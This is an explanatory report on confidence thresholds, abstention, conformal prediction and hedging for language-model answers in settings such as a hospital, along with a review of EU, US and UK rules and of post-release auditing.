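Any threshold has a coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and a selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) measured how the two change together for a Llama 2 model on trivia questions when the answers with the highest semantic entropy are withheld. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

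| Answers withheld | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers withheld, per 100 questions | Correct answers withheld, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Most uncertain 5% | 95% | 14.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Most uncertain 25% | 75% | 7.4% | 10 | 15 |

Withholding a quarter of the answers cut the selective risk by more than half, but three in five of the withheld answers were correct. A perfect estimate would have reached a selective risk of 7.4% by withholding only 9% of answers, all of them wrong.

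Even a perfect estimate has to withhold something. If a model gets a share μ of all questions wrong and the target is α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) works this out for models that pick out names in a text. To get from an error rate of 24% to 10%, the larger model must abstain at least 15.6% of the time. A smaller model that starts at 42% must abstain at least 35.6% of the time. The hospital's system got 26.5% of its test answers wrong, so a target of 5% means withholding at least 23% of them. If the hospital can't find people to deal with 23% of the questions, it needs a better model, because no confidence estimate will be good enough.

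Raising the threshold never increases coverage. It usually lowers the selective risk, but it can raise it when the model makes errors with high confidence. If 100 answers have at least 90% confidence and four of them are wrong, the selective risk is 4%. If 20 of those answers have at least 99% confidence and two of the 20 are wrong, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increases the selective risk to 10%. This possibility makes a safe threshold harder to find.

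### Certifying a threshold

After choosing a threshold, the hospital needs to test it on a held-out set, meaning marked answers that nobody used to build the estimate or choose the threshold. If the hospital marks 500 fresh answers above the threshold and finds five errors, the observed selective risk is 1%, but the true risk could be higher because the sample may have been lucky.

A statistician can work out how much higher by looking for the error rate at which such a good result would be rare. If the true rate were 2.1%, a sample of 500 would contain five errors or fewer only about 5% of the time. So the 95% upper bound is about 2.1%, and that is the figure the hospital can stand behind. To certify 1%, it would need 299 answers without an error, or 1,049 with five. (It only has to mark answers above the threshold, since the others don't affect the selective risk.)

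*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a general procedure based on this idea. The user picks a target error rate and an acceptable chance, such as 5%, of approving a threshold whose true error rate is above that target. For a given threshold, the software calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the target. The threshold passes if this probability is at most 5%. With five errors in 500 and a target of 2%, the probability is 6.5%, which is just too high for the hospital to certify even a 2% error rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also bases its rule for abstaining on an upper bound instead of the observed error rate.

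### Why trying many thresholds spoils the test

If the hospital tries every threshold on one set of marked answers and keeps the loosest one that meets the target, it has not certified that the threshold will meet the target on new questions. Researchers often choose thresholds this way, which is sensible for comparing methods in a paper. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses the loosest threshold at which the observed error rate is no higher than the target.

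Each threshold tested can pass by luck. Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates slightly above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Tests on the same answers overlap heavily, which lowers that figure, but it can still be well above 5%. Someone who keeps the loosest threshold that passes is quite likely to keep one that passed by luck.

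Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found an exact example of this in a method that three of them had published earlier. The earlier method had a small safety margin. With a target of 20%, it would accept a threshold that released 20 answers only if at most three were wrong, rather than four. Even so, for one artificial distribution of questions and 25 held-out answers, the released answers would be wrong 20.8% of the time on average.

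The simplest way to avoid the problem is to choose the threshold on one set of answers and certify it on another. Another way is to make each test stricter. With 20 candidate thresholds, the hospital can allow each a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which keeps the total within 5%. To certify an error rate below 1%, a threshold would then need 597 answers without an error instead of 299.

Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a third way, which needs no such correction. The hospital lists its thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest, and tests them in that order, each at the full 5%. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. The chance of accepting an unsafe threshold is at most 5%, because the first unsafe one on the list has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the hospital never tests the later ones. The strictest threshold must still release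 enough answers to be able to pass. At a target of 1%, a threshold that releases 200 answers fails even if all 200 are right.

Guarantees can greatly reduce coverage. Wang and colleagues also propose a fix that certifies a cautious threshold on separate answers and then loosens it by a limited amount. The table compares this fix with the earlier method at a target of 20%, for some of the models and question sets they tested.

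| Questions | Model | Earlier method: coverage | Earlier method: selective risk | Repaired method: coverage | Repaired method: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 9.3% | 97.7% | 8.3% |
| Common sense | Qwen2.5-32B | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| Trivia | Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Trivia | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |

In the last row, the repaired method withholds almost everything. Despite its theoretical flaw, the earlier method overshot the target by at most about a quarter of a point in these tests, though the results are averages over 100 repetitions and a single hospital could do worse. The older Learn then Test procedure, in two versions, released more answers than the repaired method in 51 of 60 comparisons. A hospital that wants a certified threshold may as well start with Learn then Test, which is also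 simpler.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, another family of methods, sets a threshold from the error rate the user will accept. The basic version suits questions with a fixed list of possible answers. Suppose a system assigns a probability to each of several diagnoses, and the hospital wants a shortlist that contains the right one at least 90% of the time.

1. The hospital takes 99 held-out cases and records the probability that the system gave to the right diagnosis in each.
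2. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. Say it is 12%.
3. For each new patient, the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the probability the system gives her correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the correct diagnosis is on the list. With n held-out cases and an acceptable error rate α, the hospital takes the case in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The system's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to work, but the lists get longer if they are poor.

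The 90% applies to all the lists together, not to the lists of each length. Suppose the system answers when the list has one entry and refers the patient to a specialist when it has several. Its answers could be wrong more than 10% of the time if the long lists are nearly always right. A hospital that plans to act only on the one-entry lists has to certify those separately.

### Deleting doubtful claims from long answers

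A request for a discharge letter has too many possible answers to list. Instead of listing answers, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make the answer less specific until it is probably true. In their example, a sentence says that Abraham Lincoln was "born in Idaho" and was the 16th president of the United States. Removing the birthplace makes the sentence correct.

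The software first splits each held-out answer into separate claims and scores each one. In the version that worked best, the score was the number of times the claim turned up in five more answers to the same question. People then mark every claim as true or false. For each answer, the software finds the lowest cutoff that removes all the false claims. If an answer's claims score 5 (true), 4 (true), 3 (false), 2 (true) and 1 (false), that cutoff is just above 3, which also removes a true claim. For a 90% target and 99 held-out answers, the software sorts the 99 cutoffs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. In every new answer, it deletes the claims that score below this cutoff.

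Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three sets. They marked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' earlier marking. Before any claims were deleted, fewer than a third of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Deleting about half of the claims raised that share to about 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth of the steps raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points.

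An answer can meet the target and still be useless, because the method counts an empty answer, which contains no false claims, as a success. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine. At a 90% target, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer. Over a large set of medical questions, it kept an average of only 24% of the claims, or 39% with a better way of scoring them.

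Cherian and colleagues suggest choosing how much of an answer to keep and reporting the probability that the kept text contains no false claims. Their method kept almost all of the vaccine answer, at a probability of 63%. This is more honest than returning an empty answer with a 90% guarantee, and it gives a long answer something close to a confidence estimate. But a 63% probability leaves more than one chance in three of a false claim, so a doctor should think hard before passing on such advice.

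Deleting claims can also damage the rest of the answer. Removing one step of a proof can leave the next step without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. In medicine, the filter might delete a warning. "Take one tablet a day" may be true and still harm a patient if a low confidence score led the filter to delete the next sentence, which told her not to take it with her other medicine.

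### What the guarantee covers

If the hospital certifies a threshold with Learn then Test at the 5% level, it can be 95% confident that the threshold meets the target. A conformal guarantee is weaker in this respect because it averages over the held-out sets the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that misses the target. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into 25 for setting the cutoff and 25 for testing it, and the share of fully correct answers varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Larger sets would reduce this variation.

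Both guarantees are averages over patients. A valid certificate can therefore hide a high error rate for children, as the hospital's 95% label did. Cherian and colleagues found the same pattern in biographies, where Mohri and Hashimoto's filter was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages had few visitors, probably because the model's training data contained less about them.

The hospital can name groups in advance and require the system to meet the target in each. Cherian and colleagues do this for long answers, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does it for rules that answer or abstain. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to each prompt, but its basic guarantee still holds only on average. No method can guarantee 95% for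 every individual patient unless it makes strong assumptions about the data or gives answers too vague to use. Similarly, a lawyer can tell a client that the system is right in 95% of cases like those in the test, but not that the client's own case has a 95% guarantee.

The words "like those in the test" matter because none of these guarantees holds under distribution shift. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cutoff for a small Qwen model using claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of fully correct answers then fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the held-out answers as well brought the share back up to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. A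 hospital that changes its model should therefore assume that the guarantee no longer holds.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

All these rules withhold some correct answers. Yona and colleagues, who estimated that loss in a simulation, propose that models should answer and accurately express their uncertainty. Instead of abstaining, a model could write "I think it was 1987, but I'm not certain". The user would then get both the correct and the wrong answers, all with a warning.

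They would also redefine hallucination to include only confident errors. A false statement with a suitable hedge would count as a mistaken guess. They compare the model to a doctor who is sometimes wrong, but whom patients trust because she tells them whether a diagnosis is firm or a hunch.

Yona and colleagues propose that a hedge is honest when it matches the model's own uncertainty, which they define by how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. They argue that this is an easier goal than accuracy, since a developer can compare a model's words with its own behaviour without knowing the correct answer. However, a model that always repeats the same misconception may state it firmly and still count as honest. Yona and colleagues accept this, call such errors "honest mistakes", and expect that only improving the model's knowledge will remove them.

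*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of models' reasoning with three measures of internal confidence and found frequent mismatches. Training a model to reason didn't reduce them, and prompts that help ordinary models hedge mostly didn't work on reasoning models. The three measures also gave different results for the same text, which weakens the claim that honesty is easy to check.

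One of their results shows that honest wording does not guarantee accurate answers. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters answered only 6.3% of a set of extremely hard expert questions correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its wording averaged 0.68 for decisiveness, and the three measures of internal confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. These scores describe its reasoning steps, not its final answers, and similar averages can hide mismatches. But even if its wording had matched its internal confidence perfectly, the model would have sounded fairly confident while answering almost all the questions incorrectly.

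The more practical objection is that people can act on a hedged falsehood. If a model writes "the dose is probably 50 mg" and the right dose is 5 mg, a nurse in a hurry may give 50. Hedges also get lost. A program that copies the dose into a patient's record will drop the "probably", and a lawyer may paste a doubtful citation into a brief and later forget that it was doubtful. The new definition would count fewer of these errors as hallucinations, but just as many patients would get the wrong dose.

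Hedging is a good substitute for abstention when the user has time to check the answer and can use a lead. A historian looking for a date, for example, is better off with an uncertain guess than with nothing. Abstaining is better when the next step is automatic or can't be undone. In other cases, the choice depends on whether users pay attention to hedges.

### How people judge a model's answers

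In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read a question and a model's answer with its explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. Participants couldn't see the model's own confidence, which the researchers had taken from its token probabilities.

With the models' normal explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

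| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. So the models had useful information about their own errors, but very little of it reached the reader. The models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about. Newer models make fewer errors, but they also write better explanations, so there is little reason to expect people to find the remaining errors more easily.

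In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. As one would hope, people gave the lowest estimates when the model wrote "I am not sure", higher ones when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and the highest when it wrote "I am sure". Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, but no better at spotting errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase about how sure it was, a difference that could easily be chance.

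The researchers then looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This supports Yona and colleagues, since honest hedges seem to inform people. The result may understate the benefit, because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence, so participants had no chance to learn that "I am sure" indicated the model's confidence.

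But the people with well-matched wording didn't answer the multiple-choice questions any more accurately. Participants in these experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better one. A pharmacist with a drug handbook is much better able to find the right answer, so the result applies more to patients and people representing themselves in court than to professional reviewers.

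### What to show, and to whom

These experiments suggest that the software should control how an answer expresses confidence. If the model writes freely, its phrases will be a poor guide to how reliable the answer is, and doctors will trust its long explanations more than they should. The software can begin each answer with a short phrase based on the tested estimate and keep the explanation brief unless the doctor asks for more.

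Steyvers and colleagues tested only phrases, so their results don't show whether "60%" would work better than "I am somewhat sure". Numbers have the clear advantage of distinguishing levels of confidence that most people would describe as "sure". If an error costs a hundred times as much as a review, an answer at 95% needs a review and an answer at 99.5% doesn't. But a busy doctor may treat those two numbers alike. A hospital can find out which format works better by giving numbers to some doctors and phrases to others for a month, and counting the errors each group catches. Where the threshold is very high, it is safer for the software to hold back answers that fall below it than to show a number and rely on the doctor to remember the rule.

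Someone has to handle the answers that the software holds back. If it refers 400 of every 1,000 answers to a pharmacist who spends five minutes on each, the reviews take about 33 hours. The hospital needs to know this before it sets the threshold. Otherwise the pharmacists will have to hurry, and their reviews will be less reliable than the hospital assumed.

Review is also monotonous when most of the answers are right. The tax company's estimate flagged 2,000 answers, of which 160 were wrong, so a reviewer who approved them all without reading them would be right 92% of the time. A company can measure how carefully its reviewers work by mixing in a few answers it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch.

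The share of errors that the pharmacists catch can matter more than the confidence threshold. Suppose the hospital's system releases 600 of 1,000 answers with a selective risk of 2%, so 12 of them are wrong. It refers the other 400 to the pharmacists, and 140 of those are wrong. If the pharmacists catch 90% of the errors, they miss 14. Raising the threshold might send them another 100 answers, containing five errors. They would catch four or five of those, but the extra review would take more than eight hours. If they instead caught 95% of the errors in the original 400 answers, they would stop seven more.

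Showing the pharmacist a draft answer could lower the catch rate, if professionals lean towards the model's answer as the participants in the experiments did. When an answer is more likely wrong than right, the hospital might do better to send only the question. Starting from nothing takes the pharmacist longer, but a bad draft saves little time anyway. A complete rule could look like this:

| Situation | What the software does |
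|---|---|
| Confidence is above the certified threshold for this group of patients | Shows the answer to the doctor |
| Confidence is between 50% and the threshold | Sends the answer and its sources to a pharmacist |
| Confidence is below 50%, or the question is unlike those in the test | Sends only the question to a pharmacist |
| A review is needed and no pharmacist is available | Shows the doctor a notice that there is no answer yet |

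A hospital is most likely to leave out the last row. When nobody is available to review answers at three in the morning, staff will want the software to release them anyway. Unless the hospital decides beforehand that the software will withhold these answers, the threshold will apply only when reviewers are working.

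## What regulators and safety assessors require before and after release

Regulators and safety assessors make four kinds of demand on a company that wants to release an AI system: to report the system's overall accuracy, disclose its limitations, let people oversee it, and give a confidence estimate for each output. The first three are common, but as of December 2026, none of the main rules and standards in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires the confidence estimate as a general condition of deployment.

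### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets the most detailed duties. Its strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which it defines through two lists. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and the courts. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. Software that recommends doses to doctors would probably be high-risk through Annex I. A lawyer's research tool probably wouldn't be high-risk, because the entry on courts covers systems for judges. These duties would therefore do little about invented citations in lawyers' briefs.

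The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level, with the metrics they used, in the instructions.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system's instructions to disclose foreseeable risks and any known circumstances that could affect accuracy. The instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate". If a supplier's software got 95% of its confident answers right for adults and 55% for children, the supplier would struggle to argue that reporting those figures was not appropriate.

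Article 13 is also the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring a confidence estimate. Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must, "where applicable", help them do so. A strict assessor could argue that a doctor can't interpret a recommended dose without knowing how likely it is to be right. But the article doesn't mention probabilities, and a supplier could reply that a link to the relevant guideline is enough.

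The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can monitor, override and stop. The people overseeing a system must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act requires a check on individual outputs in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name in a database. Two competent people must each confirm the identification before a deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This check does not require a numerical measure of the system's confidence.

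None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, partly because the technical standards were late. It left the articles on accuracy, transparency and oversight unchanged.

A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, it must still comply by 2 August 2030. A summary by the law firm Cooley gives 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems that public authorities use, but the regulation gives that date in its paragraph on older systems. The 2030 deadline may therefore not apply to new software that a public hospital buys in 2029.

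The same regulation changed the rules for heavy industry, one of DNV's main markets. It removed machinery from the products to which most high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation also narrowed the term "safety component". Software that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts, unless its "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety. A chatbot that invents a pressure limit for an engineer could be hard to classify. The invented limit is dangerous, but the software produced it the same way it produces correct answers, so its maker might deny that it malfunctioned.

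### American and British regulators

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its reviewers can ask a manufacturer for evidence about a particular device, which could include evidence about confidence estimates. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on how to test, label and monitor AI-enabled devices. FDA guidance documents are recommendations, even in their final form.

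Policy on generative AI, which includes language models, is at an earlier stage. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper seeking comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it contains 26 questions and proposes rating devices partly by how independently they act, from giving information without directing any action to acting without supervision. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as competing.

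Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale, and to rely more on monitoring afterwards. This idea is in tension with DNV's condition. The agency could accept more uncertainty about the device as a whole and still ask for a confidence estimate with each answer, but the manufacturer might have tested that estimate only lightly before doctors began to use it.

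The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses hallucination in its generative AI profile of July 2024. NIST calls it "confabulation" and uses the word for any false content that a system presents confidently, a broader meaning than some researchers give it. NIST's suggestions include checking the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, and it warns against judging a system from a few anecdotes. The profile is voluntary and can't impose legal conditions on deployment, though a customer can write parts of it into a contract.

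The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI medical devices under its supervision. One product in the first round used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. The trials help the regulator work out what evidence to ask for. They impose no duty on other companies, and a company that takes part still needs the usual approval to sell its device.

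### Industrial assessors

An assessor such as DNV has no power to forbid anything, but an operator can require its suppliers by contract to follow the assessor's standards. DNV publishes recommended practices that can be used this way, including one from 2023 on the assurance of AI-enabled systems. The guide in which DNV calls it "essential" to quantify a model's confidence is an explanatory article, not a recommended practice. In it, DNV lists standard benchmarks and industry-specific guidelines among the things that people still need to create.

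The table compares the four kinds of demand. It leaves out the AI Airlock, which makes none of them.

| Demand | EU AI Act, from 2027–28 | FDA guidance | NIST profile | DNV's guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report overall accuracy | Required | Recommended | Suggested | Not its subject |
| Disclose limitations | Required | Recommended | Suggested | Not its subject |
| Provide human oversight | Required | Depends on the device | Suggested | Suggested for uncertain cases |
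| Give a confidence estimate for each output | Not mentioned | Not a general condition | Not a legal condition | Called essential |

The only document in the table that treats a confidence estimate as essential is therefore one that nobody has to follow.

### Should regulators require a confidence estimate?

The best argument for requiring developers to measure a model's confidence is that human oversight doesn't work well otherwise. Article 14 gives a doctor the power to override a wrong answer, but she has to recognise that it's wrong first. People in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could barely recognise wrong answers from a model's explanations, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't help her judge a particular answer. If she is only kept aware of automation bias, she has to be suspicious of every answer, which is hard to keep up through a twelve-hour shift.

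A requirement to measure confidence could also push suppliers to release token probabilities, which many now withhold. The European Union's amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If complying meant producing a confidence estimate, the supplier would find it harder to withhold the probabilities.

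But the methods for measuring confidence are immature, as the AUROC figures collected by Yona and colleagues show. A legal requirement wouldn't improve the estimates, but it would put them in every product, including products whose makers would otherwise have admitted that their estimates didn't work.

There is also no agreed way to measure success. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* observes that the AI Act doesn't clearly define even accuracy. Heydari and Alavi found no consensus on what counts as a hallucination, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. DNV notes that people also disagree about how finely to divide long answers before scoring them.

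These gaps would make a simple rule easy to evade. Suppose the law required every answer to include a calibrated confidence estimate. The supplier of the hospital's first system, which was right 73.5% of the time, could comply by printing "73.5%" next to every answer. If the regulator then added a minimum AUROC, the supplier could meet it by padding the test with questions about invented drugs. To close both loopholes, the regulator would have to specify the test questions, and the right questions differ from one hospital to the next.

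The most serious objection is that a requirement could do harm by giving false assurance. The "95%" that the hospital's first system printed next to children's doses was worse than no number, and doctors would have had even more reason to trust it if the law had required one.

Regulators could avoid much of this with a narrower rule, under which only companies that use a confidence estimate to release answers without review must prove that it works. These companies would have to report the coverage and the error rate among the released answers, measured on questions from the intended use. A supplier that gave every answer a confidence of 73.5% would gain nothing, because it would have to release every answer and report a 26.5% error rate, or release none. A hospital whose pharmacists read every answer would be exempt. European standards could probably adopt such a rule without a new law,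 because Article 15 leaves the choice of metric open and the Commission must encourage the development of ways to measure accuracy.

### What an assessor should find on file

Assessors need written evidence because they can't judge a system from a demonstration. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that shows how they comply. A hospital that relies on a confidence estimate also needs its own file, because only the hospital knows what consequences an error would have there and who is available to review answers. The table gives possible file entries for a later, better version of the hospital's system.

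| Item | Entry in the hospital's file | What the assessor should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Questions from ward doctors about doses for adults | What does the software do with a question about a child? |
| Error costs | $50 for a review, $5,000 for an average wrong dose | Who chose $5,000, and does it include the patient's losses? |
| Test data | A random sample of real questions, marked by two pharmacists | Did anyone use these answers to build the estimate or choose the threshold? |
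| Calibration and discrimination | Share correct at each confidence level, AUROC, and the error rate at every coverage | Are there separate results for each ward and each important group of patients? |
| Threshold | 99%, with 5 errors in 1,049 released answers | Are answers just above the threshold as reliable as the rest? |
| Known failures | Repeats doses from out-of-date guidelines with high confidence | Did the testers reword questions and plant false documents to look for more? |
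| Fallback | A pharmacist answers, or the doctor sees a notice that there is no answer yet | Has anyone tried this at three in the morning? |

The test result in the threshold row supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of released answers are wrong. The file should state the claim in those terms, because "99% accurate" would leave out the answers that the software withheld.

Chatrath and colleagues propose a similar record, which they call a deployment profile. It treats the software and its reviewers as one system and reports the system's reliability, how much human review it needs, its cost and the assumptions behind these figures. Before the final test, the organisation fixes its rule for sending cases to reviewers. The system qualifies only if the test results support the claim that it meets the target. If no rule meets the target, the record should show that too, because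 an assessor who sees only successful tests can't tell how many failures came before them.

Their framework also lets an organisation define success as more than a correct final answer. When an agent audits a hospital record to find out whether a scan damaged a patient's kidneys, it must find the right blood tests, use the right time window and cite its evidence. An organisation that records only verdicts will mistake luck for skill when an agent reaches the right verdict from the wrong blood test.

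### Auditing answers after release

The file describes the system on the day of the test, but once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the deployer will have to monitor it afterwards. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to tell the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents. Providers will need a monitoring plan as well, and the Commission is due to publish a template for it by 2 September 2027.

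Incident reports will cover only some of the errors. The recital in Mishcon's *Article 72* describes a serious incident as one that leads to an outcome such as death or serious damage to health or property. A wrong dose that a nurse notices in time doesn't qualify, and in practice one that nobody notices won't be reported. The reports should still be valuable, since almost nobody has recorded how medical hallucinations affect patients.

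The hospital therefore has to look for errors itself among the answers it trusts most. Pharmacists see only the doubtful answers that the software refers to them, so even if they note every mistake they find, the hospital will learn nothing about the answers it released unread, where a confident error can reach a patient. It should have pharmacists mark a random sample of the released answers in the same way as the original test.

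Suppose two pharmacists each mark the same 300 released answers every month. If 1% of released answers are wrong, the most the file allows, the sample should contain about three errors. The hospital decides in advance to withdraw the software if the pharmacists find eight or more.

| True error rate among released answers | Chance that a month's audit finds eight or more errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
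| 3% | 68% |
| 5% | 98% |

Even if the true error rate were exactly 1%, this trigger would raise a false alarm only about once in seven or eight years. It is good at detecting a collapse in accuracy but slow to detect a moderate decline. If the software releases 6,000 answers a month and the error rate rises to 3%, doctors will receive about 180 wrong answers in the first month, and the audit has about a one in three chance of missing the increase. A larger sample would help, but this one already takes 50 hours of pharmacists' time at five minutes an answer. An error count also ignores how serious each error is, so one released answer that could have killed a patient should be enough to suspend the software while somebody investigates the cause.

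The hospital has to be able to withdraw the software in practice, which means keeping the staff needed to carry out the fallback described in the file. If it has cut its pharmacy staff because the software was performing so well, its managers will find reasons to keep the software running after the eighth error.

### When to test again

An audit finds a problem after it has reached users. When a hospital knows that something is about to change, it can do better by retesting the system first.

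The most obvious time to test again is when the model is updated. Post-training made confident errors much more common in the models that Huang and colleagues tested, so an update that makes a model more pleasant to use could also make its confidence estimate unreliable. The hospital should ask its supplier for notice of updates and, where possible, for the right to stay on the tested version. It should also test changes to the prompt, since Simhi and colleagues found that even a request for accuracy can cause errors.

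The users can change while the software stays the same. If the children's ward gets access, its questions will differ from those in the test, and a confidence estimate trained on marked answers may be no better than a measure of consistency. The facts can change too. DNV gives the example of a model trained on data up to 2023 that is asked about the 2025 emission standards for shipping. When a regulator changes a limit, a correct answer can become a confident error, so the hospital should retest the affected questions whenever it adopts a new guideline.

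To retest the software after an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same questions and have pharmacists mark only the answers whose meaning has changed. If the new version gives the same answer to 950 of 1,049 questions, that leaves 99 to mark. The confidence estimates may have changed even where the answers haven't, so the hospital must also recheck which answers the software would release. It should replace the questions from time to time, because a supplier that sees the results after every update will end up tuning its system to those questions.

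If the hospital changes only the threshold, it may not have to rerun the software. Chatrath and colleagues point out that an organisation can test a new rule on saved results when people review only the finished work. When a person can step in partway through an agent's task, the agent's later steps depend on what that person did, so the organisation has to run or simulate the task again.

Both shortcuts depend on good records. For each answer, the hospital should save the question, the confidence estimate, the documents the software used, the version of the model and the prompt. Article 26 will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which is short given that faults like those in Horizon can go undiscovered for years.
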